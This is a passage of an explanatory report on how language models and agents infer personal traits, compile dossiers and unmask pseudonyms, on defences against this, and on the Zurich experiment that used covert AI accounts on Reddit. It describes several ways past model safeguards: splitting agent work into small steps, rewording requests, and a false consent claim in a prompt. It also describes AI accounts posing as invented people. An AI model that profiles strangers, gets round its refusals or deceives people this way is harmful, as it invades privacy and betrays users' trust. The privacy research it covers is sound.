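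The researchers wrote the labels themselves because they did not want to pass strangers' personal data to paid annotators. They read each profile, noted the traits they could infer, and rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard each trait was to infer. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models got only the text of the comments. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels, of which the researchers kept the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3.

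| Trait | GPT-4's first guess matches the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |
| All eight | 85.5% |

One of GPT-4's first three guesses matched the label 95.2% of the time, but three guesses cover every possible answer for sex, so its first-guess accuracy of 85.5% is more useful. Smaller models did worse, with Meta's Llama 2 reaching 51% at 7 billion parameters and 66% at 70 billion.

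Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers and took a 240th of the time. The labelling took 112 hours, or about 13 minutes per profile, and a 240th of that is about three seconds.

### How small clues add up

Suppose a user named Sam never mentions a job. One comment describes 3 a.m. as a normal time to get up, another complains about the price of flour, and a third asks how to treat forearm burns from hot trays. Many people might write one of these comments, but few would write all three.

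Some simple arithmetic shows why the combination is so much stronger. Let one worker in 1,000 be a baker, and let the three remarks be 30, 20 and 10 times as likely to come from a baker as from anyone else. Before anyone reads a comment, the odds that Sam is a baker are 1 to 999. Each remark multiplies them:

odds = (1 / 999) × 30 × 20 × 10 ≈ 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%, up from 3% after the first remark and 38% after the second.

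Logistic regression also adds up clues, but a language model's training text includes enough about bakeries for it to connect burnt forearms with trays without any labelled examples of bakers. It may still weigh the clues incorrectly. Multiplying 20 by 10 is correct only if the clues are independent, and these are not quite. Pizza makers also buy flour and get burnt, so the two remarks together are weaker evidence for a bakery than the product implies. A guess based on many overlapping clues can therefore look more certain than it is.

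Breadth of knowledge matters as much as reasoning. In one example from *Beyond Memorization*, someone complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 identifies the city as Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. A human reader from elsewhere would have to look it up. GPT-4 did better on labels rated difficulty 4, for which the researchers had often needed a search engine, than on those rated difficulty 3, which took more reasoning.

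A chatbot can ask people for clues instead of waiting for them. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with the hidden task of finding out where its users lived and their age and sex. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played both roles, with instructions to the simulated users not to reveal the information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot was right 59% of the time. Real people might reveal more or less than GPT-4 did.

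### From pasted comments to a username

In July 2025 Alizadeh and colleagues showed that a model with web access could profile someone starting from a username, whereas in 2023 somebody still had to collect the comments. They ran two tests. In the survey of 1,384 Twitter users, GPT-4o identified political leaning 59% of the time. For the other test, they created 48 accounts on X, one for every combination of four age bands, two genders, two political leanings and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account, along with biographies and profile pictures, and research assistants published the posts over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27.

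A third of the accounts had a picture and a biography, a third only a biography and a third only a picture, so the researchers could see what the models relied on. They found that the models used names and pictures to guess gender and political orientation, which biased the answers for some groups. Most of the bias disappeared among the survey participants, whose accounts were older and more active. The researchers suspect a bias against accounts with little activity. There were too few accounts to confirm this, but it is plausible, because a model that finds hardly any posts can still base its answer on the name and picture. The person asking might not notice that it did so.

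If a user has written thousands of comments, they may not fit into one request. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) had GPT-4o read a user's comments one at a time and note people, places, jobs, habits and the relations between them. The notes form a network in which every entry links to the comment it came from. To guess a trait, the model looks up the relevant part of the network and cites the entries it used.

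The network did not make the guesses more accurate. On a test set of invented users, GraphProfiler was right 86.7% of the time, against 88.7% for the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives the model all the text at once. The researchers also tested both methods on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments between them, but only for age and sex. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time and the simpler method 92.1%, even though the simpler method failed on seven users because their histories were too long.

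The network also lists the comments behind each guess. For the typical Reddit user, it cited about 3% of their comments, or about 13 for someone with 450, the average in this set. Two people who judged the comments without knowing how they had been chosen found that the cited ones supported the guess 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random comments by the same user. GPT-4o got the trait right in 52% of cases when given only the cited comments, and in 7.5% when given the same number of random ones. A few comments contain much of the information, as Lee and colleagues had found for political party.

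### Agents that compile dossiers

An agent is a language model that can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, opening pages and deciding what to look for next. If an agent can find a page that states a person's trait, it doesn't have to infer that trait from the person's comments.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a person's name and employer or university. They tested it on 30 volunteers who had each been first author of a paper at a computer science conference. For less than three dollars per person, the agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found about 96 facts, 93% of them correct. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. Academics leave an unusually large public record, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations,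 who checked the results themselves. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agent found 68 facts per person in six minutes, 92% of them correct.

Most of the facts concerned achievements, careers and online accounts, but the agent also combined facts to infer new ones. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work during the week, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both cities. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all three.

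*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, is the largest comparison with professionals. Agents and professional investigators answered intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, and the agents matched the investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), three private investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators, who could use AI and their usual professional tools, worked for about four hours per case and got 55% right at an average cost of $284. The agent got 55% right for $16 and, with more time, 78% for $70. The sample was small, and the investigators were not allowed to use some methods they might use in an ordinary case, such as visiting a street or phoning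 a neighbour.

The researchers also had the agent write dossiers on about 140 people, each about 12,800 words long with 12 photographs, at a cost of about $100. According to 爱范儿, 89 volunteers read theirs in full and rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce an equivalent dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Four in five found something that shocked them. The agent discovered one volunteer's hidden affair by noticing that two relationships overlapped. Another volunteer was sure that their home address had never appeared online. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent sometimes used methods beyond web search, such as inferring someone's time zone from when they saved changes to their code.

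The dossiers were accurate on the whole, but 97% of the readers found at least one mistake, according to 爱范儿. The agent mistook a Facebook account in the name of a family's cat for a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, an error that person thought could end a career. The readers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm. A stranger who reads such a dossier has no way to tell which statements are false.

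A third kind of agent tries to identify the person behind a pseudonym. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes a study by researchers from ETH Zurich and Anthropic in which this cost one to four dollars per profile. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports the researchers' projection that, with a pool of a million candidates, recall would be about 35% at a precision of 90%. At those rates, the program would name about 39 of every 100 pseudonymous users, about 35 of them correctly.

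The studies measured quite different things, and few of them tested the traits that governments and advertisers have used to sort people.

| Study | What the model had to find | Traits that define a social group |
|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Eight traits from comments | Age, sex, education, income |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Four traits from a username | Age, gender, social status, politics |
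| Khan and colleagues | Eight traits of invented users, two of real ones | Age and sex for real users |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Facts about a named person | Mostly none |
| Paleka and colleagues | Answers about family, relationships and location | None |

Only the username study tested politics, and none of the five tested religion or ethnicity. The 18-fold saving therefore applies to finding facts, and nobody has shown that an agent can guess a stranger's religion 18 times more cheaply than a detective. The skills probably carry over, though. GPT-4 got place of birth right more than nine times out of ten, and birthplace is often a strong proxy for ethnicity or religion. An agent that can find a home address can presumably also find a photograph of the person at a parish fête, which would make their religion fairly obvious.

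The fall in cost matters in its own right, because the effort of an investigation used to protect people whom nobody had a special reason to investigate. A $2,200 dossier requires such a reason, but at $3 or even $100 each, a company or government can profile everyone on a list to see who is of interest. It can also afford to write a separate argument for each reader, as researchers from the University of Zurich did with unwitting Reddit users.

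### What the scores mean

GPT-4 was right about 85.5% of the labels it could be scored on, but those were only 26% of the possible total. The 520 profiles had room for 4,160 labels, eight per person, and the researchers could assign only 1,066 with reasonable certainty. Nobody knew the answers for the rest, so GPT-4's guesses about them could not be scored, and a real profiler would not know which group a guess belonged to.

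Many of the labels were also easy. The researchers gave 311 of the original 1,184 a difficulty of 1, which mostly meant the person had more or less stated the trait, and another 561 a difficulty of 2. Some of the 85.5% therefore comes from reading stated traits rather than inferring them, as in the older studies.

The labels are also perceived labels, because the researchers guessed them from the same comments that the model saw. A model that shares a stereotype with the researchers is scored as correct when it makes the same mistake, such as taking the Dutch boy with hearts in his tweets for a girl. The researchers' high certainty doesn't prevent this, since people can feel certain about a guess based on a stereotype.

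Invented users avoid the problem, because whoever invents them decides their age and job. They also let researchers publish a test set without exposing anyone, which is why Staab and colleagues released 525 synthetic examples and kept the real profiles private. In SynthPAI, the set of invented users in Khan's study, language models write comments as characters with given traits. But a model told to write as a 60-year-old woman on a low income will rely on its stereotype of such a person, and another model with a similar stereotype will recognise it. In the username study, GPT-4o wrote the posts and was then one of the models that had to guess the users' traits. Alizadeh and colleagues regard their results on these accounts as a lower limit because the accounts were new and had few posts, but shared stereotypes could also have made the results too high.

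Scores on the same dataset aren't always comparable either. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, ran the method of Staab and colleagues with GPT-4o on SynthPAI, and it was right 70.6% of the time. Khan and colleagues got 88.7% with the same method, model and dataset, but they kept only 700 of the labels and accepted any answer compatible with the truth, such as an age range that contained the real age or a country instead of a city. This 18-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods that these papers report.

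The tests on real people who reported their own traits are more convincing. The 208 Reddit users in Khan's study had stated their age and sex in the short tag that some subreddits display beside a username, and the researchers removed comments that gave the answer away. The simpler method still scored 92%, which is strong evidence that ordinary conversation reveals age and sex.

### Hiding the clues

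The obvious defence is to remove names and places before posting. To test this, Staab and colleagues ran all the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that finds names, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, and replaced each with an asterisk. They then tested GPT-4 again on the five traits the tool covers.

| How hard the researchers found the inference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
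|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 85.0% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| After masking | 43.9% | 59.2% | 64.2% | 52.6% | 61.5% |

Masking halves the accuracy for traits that people state, but reduces it much less for traits that a reader has to infer. (The last column is based on at most 20 labels.) After the tool had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still used regional words and local habits to get the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. In Sam's comments, masking would remove "3 a.m." and leave the flour and the burns, so the probability that Sam is a baker would drop from 86% to 17%. This protects Sam's privacy, but not reliably, because a fourth comment about sourdough would undo the drop.

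Masking also fills a post with asterisks, which makes it tiresome to read and discourages replies. A language model can instead rewrite the comment so that it still reads naturally. In a method that Staab's group published in 2025, one model profiles the writer and explains its guess, a second model rewrites the passages that led to it, and the two repeat this several times. Sam's burns might become "a small injury" and the flour "ingredients".

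TRACE, a method from Yan and colleagues, also gives the rewriting model the profiler's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words that receive the most attention in a small open model when it guesses the trait. GPT-3.5 identified 37% of the traits in text rewritten without these additions and 27% in text rewritten with them. To measure any loss of quality from the rewriting, the researchers had a language model score each text for preserved meaning, readability and absence of invented content.

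| Defence, tested on the 525 synthetic examples | GPT-4o's accuracy | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – |
| Masking (result for GPT-4) | 56% | not scored |
| Rewriting, 2025 method | 39% | 88% |
| Rewriting with TRACE | 28% | 87% |

TRACE's advantage depends on which model rewrites the texts. These figures are for rewrites by GPT-3.5. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts, the older method did slightly better on the same examples (26% against 27%), though TRACE stayed ahead on SynthPAI.

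The protection also varies by trait. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the profiler, TRACE cut accuracy from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth. Accuracy fell from 79% to 53% for gender, which is about chance, and only from 51% to 41% for income. When a trait has few possible answers, accuracy can never fall to zero, because random guesses are sometimes right. The same limit would apply to party in the United States.

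A quality score of 87% doesn't reflect whether a rewrite keeps the writer's voice, which people may care about more than meaning and which is the reason many of them post. Rewriting models tend to produce standard English, so someone whose dialect reveals their ethnicity would have to post in another voice to hide it.

### Making the model refuse, and other tricks

Yan's team also tried adding a string of text to the end of an unaltered comment to make the profiling model refuse. A program finds the string by trial and error, replacing pieces of it at random and keeping the changes that make a refusal more likely. This cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 54% to under 2%, and the comment with the string added was 98% similar to the original by a standard measure. A Qwen model still answered after beginning to refuse, so the team searched instead for a string that pushed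 it towards a wrong answer, and its accuracy dropped from 58% to 10%.

This is the basis for the abstract's claim that the combined defence reduces accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. The claim holds for models that anyone can download, because the search needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. The researchers could not run the search on GPT-4o or Gemini. A profiler who gets a refusal can also guess, and Yan and colleagues calculate that the guess would be right about 14% of the time. Anyone who looks at the comment can also see the extra text and delete it.

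Planted text has so far done almost nothing to stop agents from profiling people. *Profiling for Pennies* tested personal pages with added passages that told a model to ignore its task or contained made-up facts. At best, 0.23% of the attempts failed. The agent extracts the relevant parts of a page before it draws any conclusions, so planted instructions rarely affect the result. According to 爱范儿, one volunteer in Paleka's study tried something subtler, thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper and changing a birth year, a home town and the dates of an internship on various profiles. The agent spent 5% of its budget on the girlfriend, but it noticed that somebody was deliberately obscuring the record. This was a single case, and a careful liar might do better, but lying consistently on every site takes a lot of work.

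The network of notes in Khan's study suggests a defence that takes less editing. If 3% of a person's comments contain most of the evidence, the person can delete or rewrite only those. Removing the comments that GraphProfiler cited lowered its success more than removing the same number at random. A person could find these comments by running GraphProfiler on their own account, so it is one of the few tools here that work the same way for attack and defence. Deletion doesn't remove archived or copied comments, or what other people publish. Several volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* had more success by sending the evidence to the sites, which then removed the original pages and their copies.

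### Do the providers' models refuse?

Language models rarely refuse to profile strangers from their comments. In 2023 the Llama 2 models refused none of the requests by Staab and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7%. Many of PaLM 2's refusals were for comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for sensitive topics probably caused them. The web-browsing models in the 2025 username study never refused.

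By 2026 some products had become more careful, but not consistently. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked models about named people, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 70% of the time without web access and never with ordinary web search. Part of that difference may be unrelated to privacy, since a model without web access may have no information about an obscure academic. Gemini's separate "deep research" mode declined every request, but the same Gemini model declined only 3% of the time inside an agent that gave it the work in small steps. The researchers then added an instruction to refuse anything that invaded privacy. Three of the four models still refused none of the steps, and GPT-4o refused 7% of one type of step. iTnews reports that agents also sometimes declined when the ETH Zurich and Anthropic researchers tested them on pseudonymous users, but that small changes to the request overcame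 the refusals each time.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, as an ordinary user might, between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. The requests covered much more than profiling, including camera networks and censorship, so the result does not measure how often ChatGPT refuses to infer personal traits.

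Providers would probably struggle to block this kind of inference without also blocking many other uses. Guessing a stranger's age from their comments works the same way as summarising a customer's needs from their emails or working out from a letter when an ancestor was born. A request to investigate a named private person is easier to recognise, and Paleka's team want AI companies to test for that kind of misuse before they release a model, as they already do for cyberattacks. Of the volunteers in that study, 42% thought that an assistant should usually refuse to profile someone and 14% that it should usually help. Refusals would not stop anyone who runs a downloaded model, such as the Llama and Qwen models in these tests.

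## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with Reddit users who believed they were talking to people. For about a third of the posts, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. The users had not consented to the experiment, which became public in April 2025. It is a good test of the common argument that researchers may analyse public posts without consent, even to infer personal traits.

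The experiment took place in r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta", so the forum has a public record of which arguments worked. Its rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

### From a posting history to an argument

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes the procedure. A model first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms. In the personalised arm, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the five traits. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply, usually after about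 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling model's instructions, which contained the false statement that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The researchers probably added this statement to prevent refusals, although language models rarely refuse such requests.

| Arm | What the models had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
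|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and five guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community style | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers stressed that all three AI arms did three to six times better than people, and that the personalised arm beat 99% of individual users. But they randomised posts only among the AI arms. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each AI reply had been chosen as the best of 16 candidates.

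The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because those posts had since been deleted. If users who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, all three AI figures are too high. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts earned 137 deltas with 1,783 comments. That is 7.7%, lower than the rate in any of the three arms, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same comments.

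The comparison between the personalised and generic arms is fairer, and it shows almost no benefit from profiling. Each arm had about 160 posts, so the personalised arm's 18.0% is 29 deltas and the generic arm's 16.8% is 27. Guessing five traits per person therefore gained about two deltas. With samples this small, the true effect could be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 10 points better. To detect a real difference of 1.2 points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts in each arm.

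Tailoring may add little. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims, some of them invented, rather than by tailoring arguments. The guesses may also have been wrong, and an argument aimed at a young conservative would not suit a middle-aged liberal. Nobody asked the posters for their real traits, so the draft contains no figure for accuracy.

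### Invented people

The accounts also claimed traits of their own. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, another writing as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third claiming to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared, so a person must have approved these.

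Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the subreddit's moderators later released. A language model labelled each comment, and the researchers checked a sample of the identity labels. In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or a personal experience. The Decoder links these claims to the personalised arm, but that arm had only about a third of the posts. Unless the released comments are an unrepresentative sample, invented identities must have been common in at least one other arm.

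The labels also mark 46.1% of the comments as having "targeted" an identity. This is weaker evidence of profiling than it seems, because the label covers any mention of a group, such as "teenagers" or "American tourists", whether or not the author belonged to it. The archive doesn't record which arm of the experiment a comment came from, so nobody outside the team can tell how the guessed traits shaped the arguments.

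According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that the comments came from an AI. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, and that Reddit's software shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 continued for months, together writing 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

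### Disclosure and aftermath

The researchers had submitted the project to an ethics committee at their university in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and gave them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rules and informed no participants, yet their draft cites the committee's approval. The moderators argue that the team switched to personalised arguments after the review without asking the committee again.

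On 17 March 2025, after collecting the data, the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April and filed a complaint with the university. They wrote that they would have refused permission, and asked the university to block publication, saying it would encourage similar experiments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication. It called the risks minimal and the insights important.

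Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described the experiment as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided, in the university's words "of their own accord", not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised to the forum, wrote that its reaction had made them regret the discomfort they had caused, and permanently stopped using the data. By then Retraction Watch had put a copy of the draft online and newspapers had reported its main figures. The decision kept the result out of the scientific record, though it was already public, and left other researchers unable to check whether the missing 583 posts matter.

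The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and promised better detection. It uses AI to look for fake accounts, according to Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026), but Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced any outcome of the legal demands or the university's inquiry.

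### Public posts and consent

The argument for analysing posts without consent is that they are public, and analysing public material needs no consent, just as a historian may read old newspapers without contacting everyone mentioned in them. On this view, inferring traits from the posts needs no consent either.

Most of the anger in April 2025 was about the fake personas, which this argument doesn't defend. A useful test of the argument is a hypothetical study in which the researchers only profiled users. They would have collected the last 100 posts and comments of about 1,000 people, saved a guess at each person's ethnicity and politics next to the username, and posted nothing in the forum.

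Many critics would not have objected to the first step of that argument. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to give data to researchers, especially those who ask first, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by actively manipulating members. The second step is controversial even when nobody infers anything. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team who analysed posts from r/schizophrenia about receiving the diagnosis. They had ethical approval and anonymised the posts, but had not asked the moderators, as the subreddit's rules require. They retracted the paper after complaints.

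The move from the second step to the third is weaker still, because an inference produces information that the user may have chosen to leave out. Suppose a user has asked one forum where to buy halal meat, complained in another about a night bus, and argued in r/ChangeMyView about teachers' pay. These remarks are public, but the entry "Muslim, about 25, lives in Leeds" is not, and the user never had the chance to decide whether to publish it. The entry may also be false, for instance if the meat was for a guest, and then the researchers hold a record that the user doesn't know about and can't correct.

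The Zurich team went through the last hundred posts of every author in the personalised arm, wrote down what it inferred and acted on it. A defender could compare this to the guesses readers make about strangers all the time, which nobody thinks require permission. But a reader who guesses someone's age from one comment doesn't usually do these things. If casual guesses are harmless because they are brief and private, the comparison does little to defend the researchers.

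*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why using public information can still violate privacy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a flow of information violates their privacy when it breaks those norms. Applying the theory involves asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. For example, a patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor may violate the patient's privacy by giving the same diagnosis to an employer.

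The Zurich experiment used people's comments in a different setting from the one where they had shared them, and for a different purpose. A user wrote about meat for people in a food forum, expecting that they might answer. The profiling model combined that remark with others from unrelated forums, inferred a religion or an ethnicity from them, and passed the result to a program designed to win an argument. The forum where the experiment took place, r/changemyview, had an explicit rule against undisclosed AI comments.

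Few cases will be that clear, because online norms are often unsettled and two members of the same forum may disagree about whether researchers belong in it. Nissenbaum's theory also risks treating whatever people are used to as right, though she allows that a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. The purpose of r/ChangeMyView is to expose people to strong arguments against their views, and a model that knew a user's background might well write better ones. So some users might accept a personalised opponent if asked, and under the theory the secrecy is a bigger problem than the profiling.

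Rainer Mühlhoff, also a philosopher, argues instead in *Predictive Privacy* (2021) that predicting sensitive information about someone, without their knowledge or against their will, can violate their privacy even if they disclosed none of it, because the prediction relies on data from many other people. Nguyen and Lim's classifier in Singapore is an example. The researchers trained it on users who had declared only their own religion, then applied it to people who had not declared theirs. Those people could not have protected themselves by staying silent about their religion or by refusing to sign a consent form.

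On this view, individual consent doesn't protect people from profiling. The profiling model in Zurich had learned how age, slang and politics go together from the writing of millions of people, so a user who opted out of its training would have been just as easy to profile. A rule about which predictions anyone may make and use could protect people, but it would have to allow for pollsters and public-health researchers, who also predict traits, often for good reasons. Mühlhoff is concerned with predictions that could lead to unequal treatment, and someone who only wants to know a group's share of a sample doesn't need to treat any member differently. The Zurich team, however, predicted traits in order to treat each person differently.

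### Harm, practicality and benefit

The most common reply to all three objections is that only harm should count. If a guess stays in a research file and nobody acts on it, the person it describes is no worse off. This argument works well for the aggregate studies of ethnicity or religion, provided the researchers keep the individual labels safe. The University of Zurich used the same reasoning when it called the experiment's risks minimal, and the researchers pointed out that they had used only broad demographic traits.

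Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, disagrees about the risks. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she defines a low-risk study as one with only the risks people face in daily life, and says that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled this one out. But her example concerns the fake identities, and harm from the guesses alone is harder to find, since they had almost no measurable effect on the arguments' success. A strict harm standard would probably allow the imagined study that only profiled people, as long as its file of usernames, ethnicities and political leanings never leaked. The difficulty is that the researchers would decide how likely a leak was, and the people in the file would be harmed if the researchers were wrong.

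The second reply is that asking for consent is impracticable. The Zurich researchers said that it would have ruined their experiment, because people who know that someone is trying to persuade them behave differently. Their point is reasonable, and ethics rules make room for it. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list the conditions under which American review boards may waive consent:

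- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver does not harm the participants' rights and welfare;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without it;
- where appropriate, they give participants the relevant information afterwards.

Hurst has a similar list and adds that participants must be able to withdraw their data after they learn of the study. She also wants researchers to ask whoever is responsible for a community, as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

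The Zurich team could easily have met the last of the American conditions, informing people afterwards. They had replied to at most 1,061 authors, each with a username, and could have sent every one a private message. Sen and colleagues note that informing people afterwards is often hard in large or anonymous online studies, and it would certainly have been hard for Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who collected data on 2.5 million Twitter users. It was also practicable for the Zurich team to ask the moderators, even if they expected a refusal.

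It is harder to say whether the study needed unwitting users at all. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) report experiments in which all participants gave informed consent, but they therefore knew they were in an experiment. OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, which deceives nobody but can't show how the original posters would have reacted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closest to the Zurich design. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.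 Covert persuasion can therefore be studied on people who have at least joined a study. But a chatbot that people have chosen to use is different from a stranger in a debating forum, so the Zurich researchers still have a real, if narrower, argument for using unwitting users.

The third reply is that the research was valuable. Governments and companies can run such campaigns without telling anyone, and the Zurich team argued that platforms need to know how well they work. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception, though she thought the experiment showed why researchers should involve the community they study. But the value of the research has to justify each part of the experiment separately. Most of what the public learned, that undisclosed models can win deltas without arousing suspicion, came from the comparison with human users,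 which needed no profiles. The profiling addressed the narrower question of whether guessed traits make arguments stronger, and 160 posts in each arm were too few to answer it.

The benefits also have to be weighed against the harm to the forum. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

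### What users and ethics boards want

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the Zurich experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Years earlier, she and Nicholas Proferes had surveyed Twitter users about research on their posts. In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), few respondents had known that researchers could use public tweets, and most thought that researchers should need consent. Their answers varied with who was doing the research, what it was about and how the researchers would present it. *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (2021), by Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, found similar results among American Facebook users, whose comfort depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose, and whether they knew about the collection.

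These results fit Nissenbaum's theory better than they fit a simple rule in either direction. But they are answers to hypothetical questions, and people do not always act as they say they would. After learning of the paper about their forum, the moderators of r/schizophrenia polled their members, who chose to keep the rule that moderators must approve research. The moderators also offered a tag that users could display beside their name to opt out of research. Nobody used it, and they removed it. Perhaps the members cared less than the complaints suggested, but a tag also draws attention to the person wearing it, while leaving the decision to the moderators requires nothing of individual members.

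The evidence on profiling itself is more limited. More of the volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues wanted AI assistants to refuse profiling requests than to help with them. But they had all agreed to let an agent profile them, so people who object most strongly are probably missing from the sample.

Ethics boards mostly regulate what researchers do to people, and much less what they infer about them. According to its *Ethics Board* page, the University of Lucerne requires review for studies that intervene on the body or put stress on the mind, and makes it optional for most others. The account posing as a rape survivor would presumably have triggered a review there, but a study that only guessed people's traits might not have. The American rules cover studies in which researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information. Public posts are not private, and the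 rules define private information partly as information a person has provided, which excludes traits that researchers infer.

Many researchers who only analyse public posts never mention an ethics board. In a 2021 review cited by Retraction Watch, just 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review or a related term. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) had a board's approval to study Reddit posts, paraphrased every example and left out usernames, on the view that people keep some expectation of privacy in public. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) removed the writers' names but did not seek their consent, and the researchers' national regulations required no review. Wikipedia's policy allows researchers to analyse its public data but not to use the site as a laboratory. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) followed this policy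 by making no edits and contacting no editors through the site. The Zurich accounts would have broken it by posting comments, but compiling a list of editors' guessed religions from their public edits might not have.

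## Facebook's inferred labels, "ethnic affinity" advertising and Cambridge Analytica

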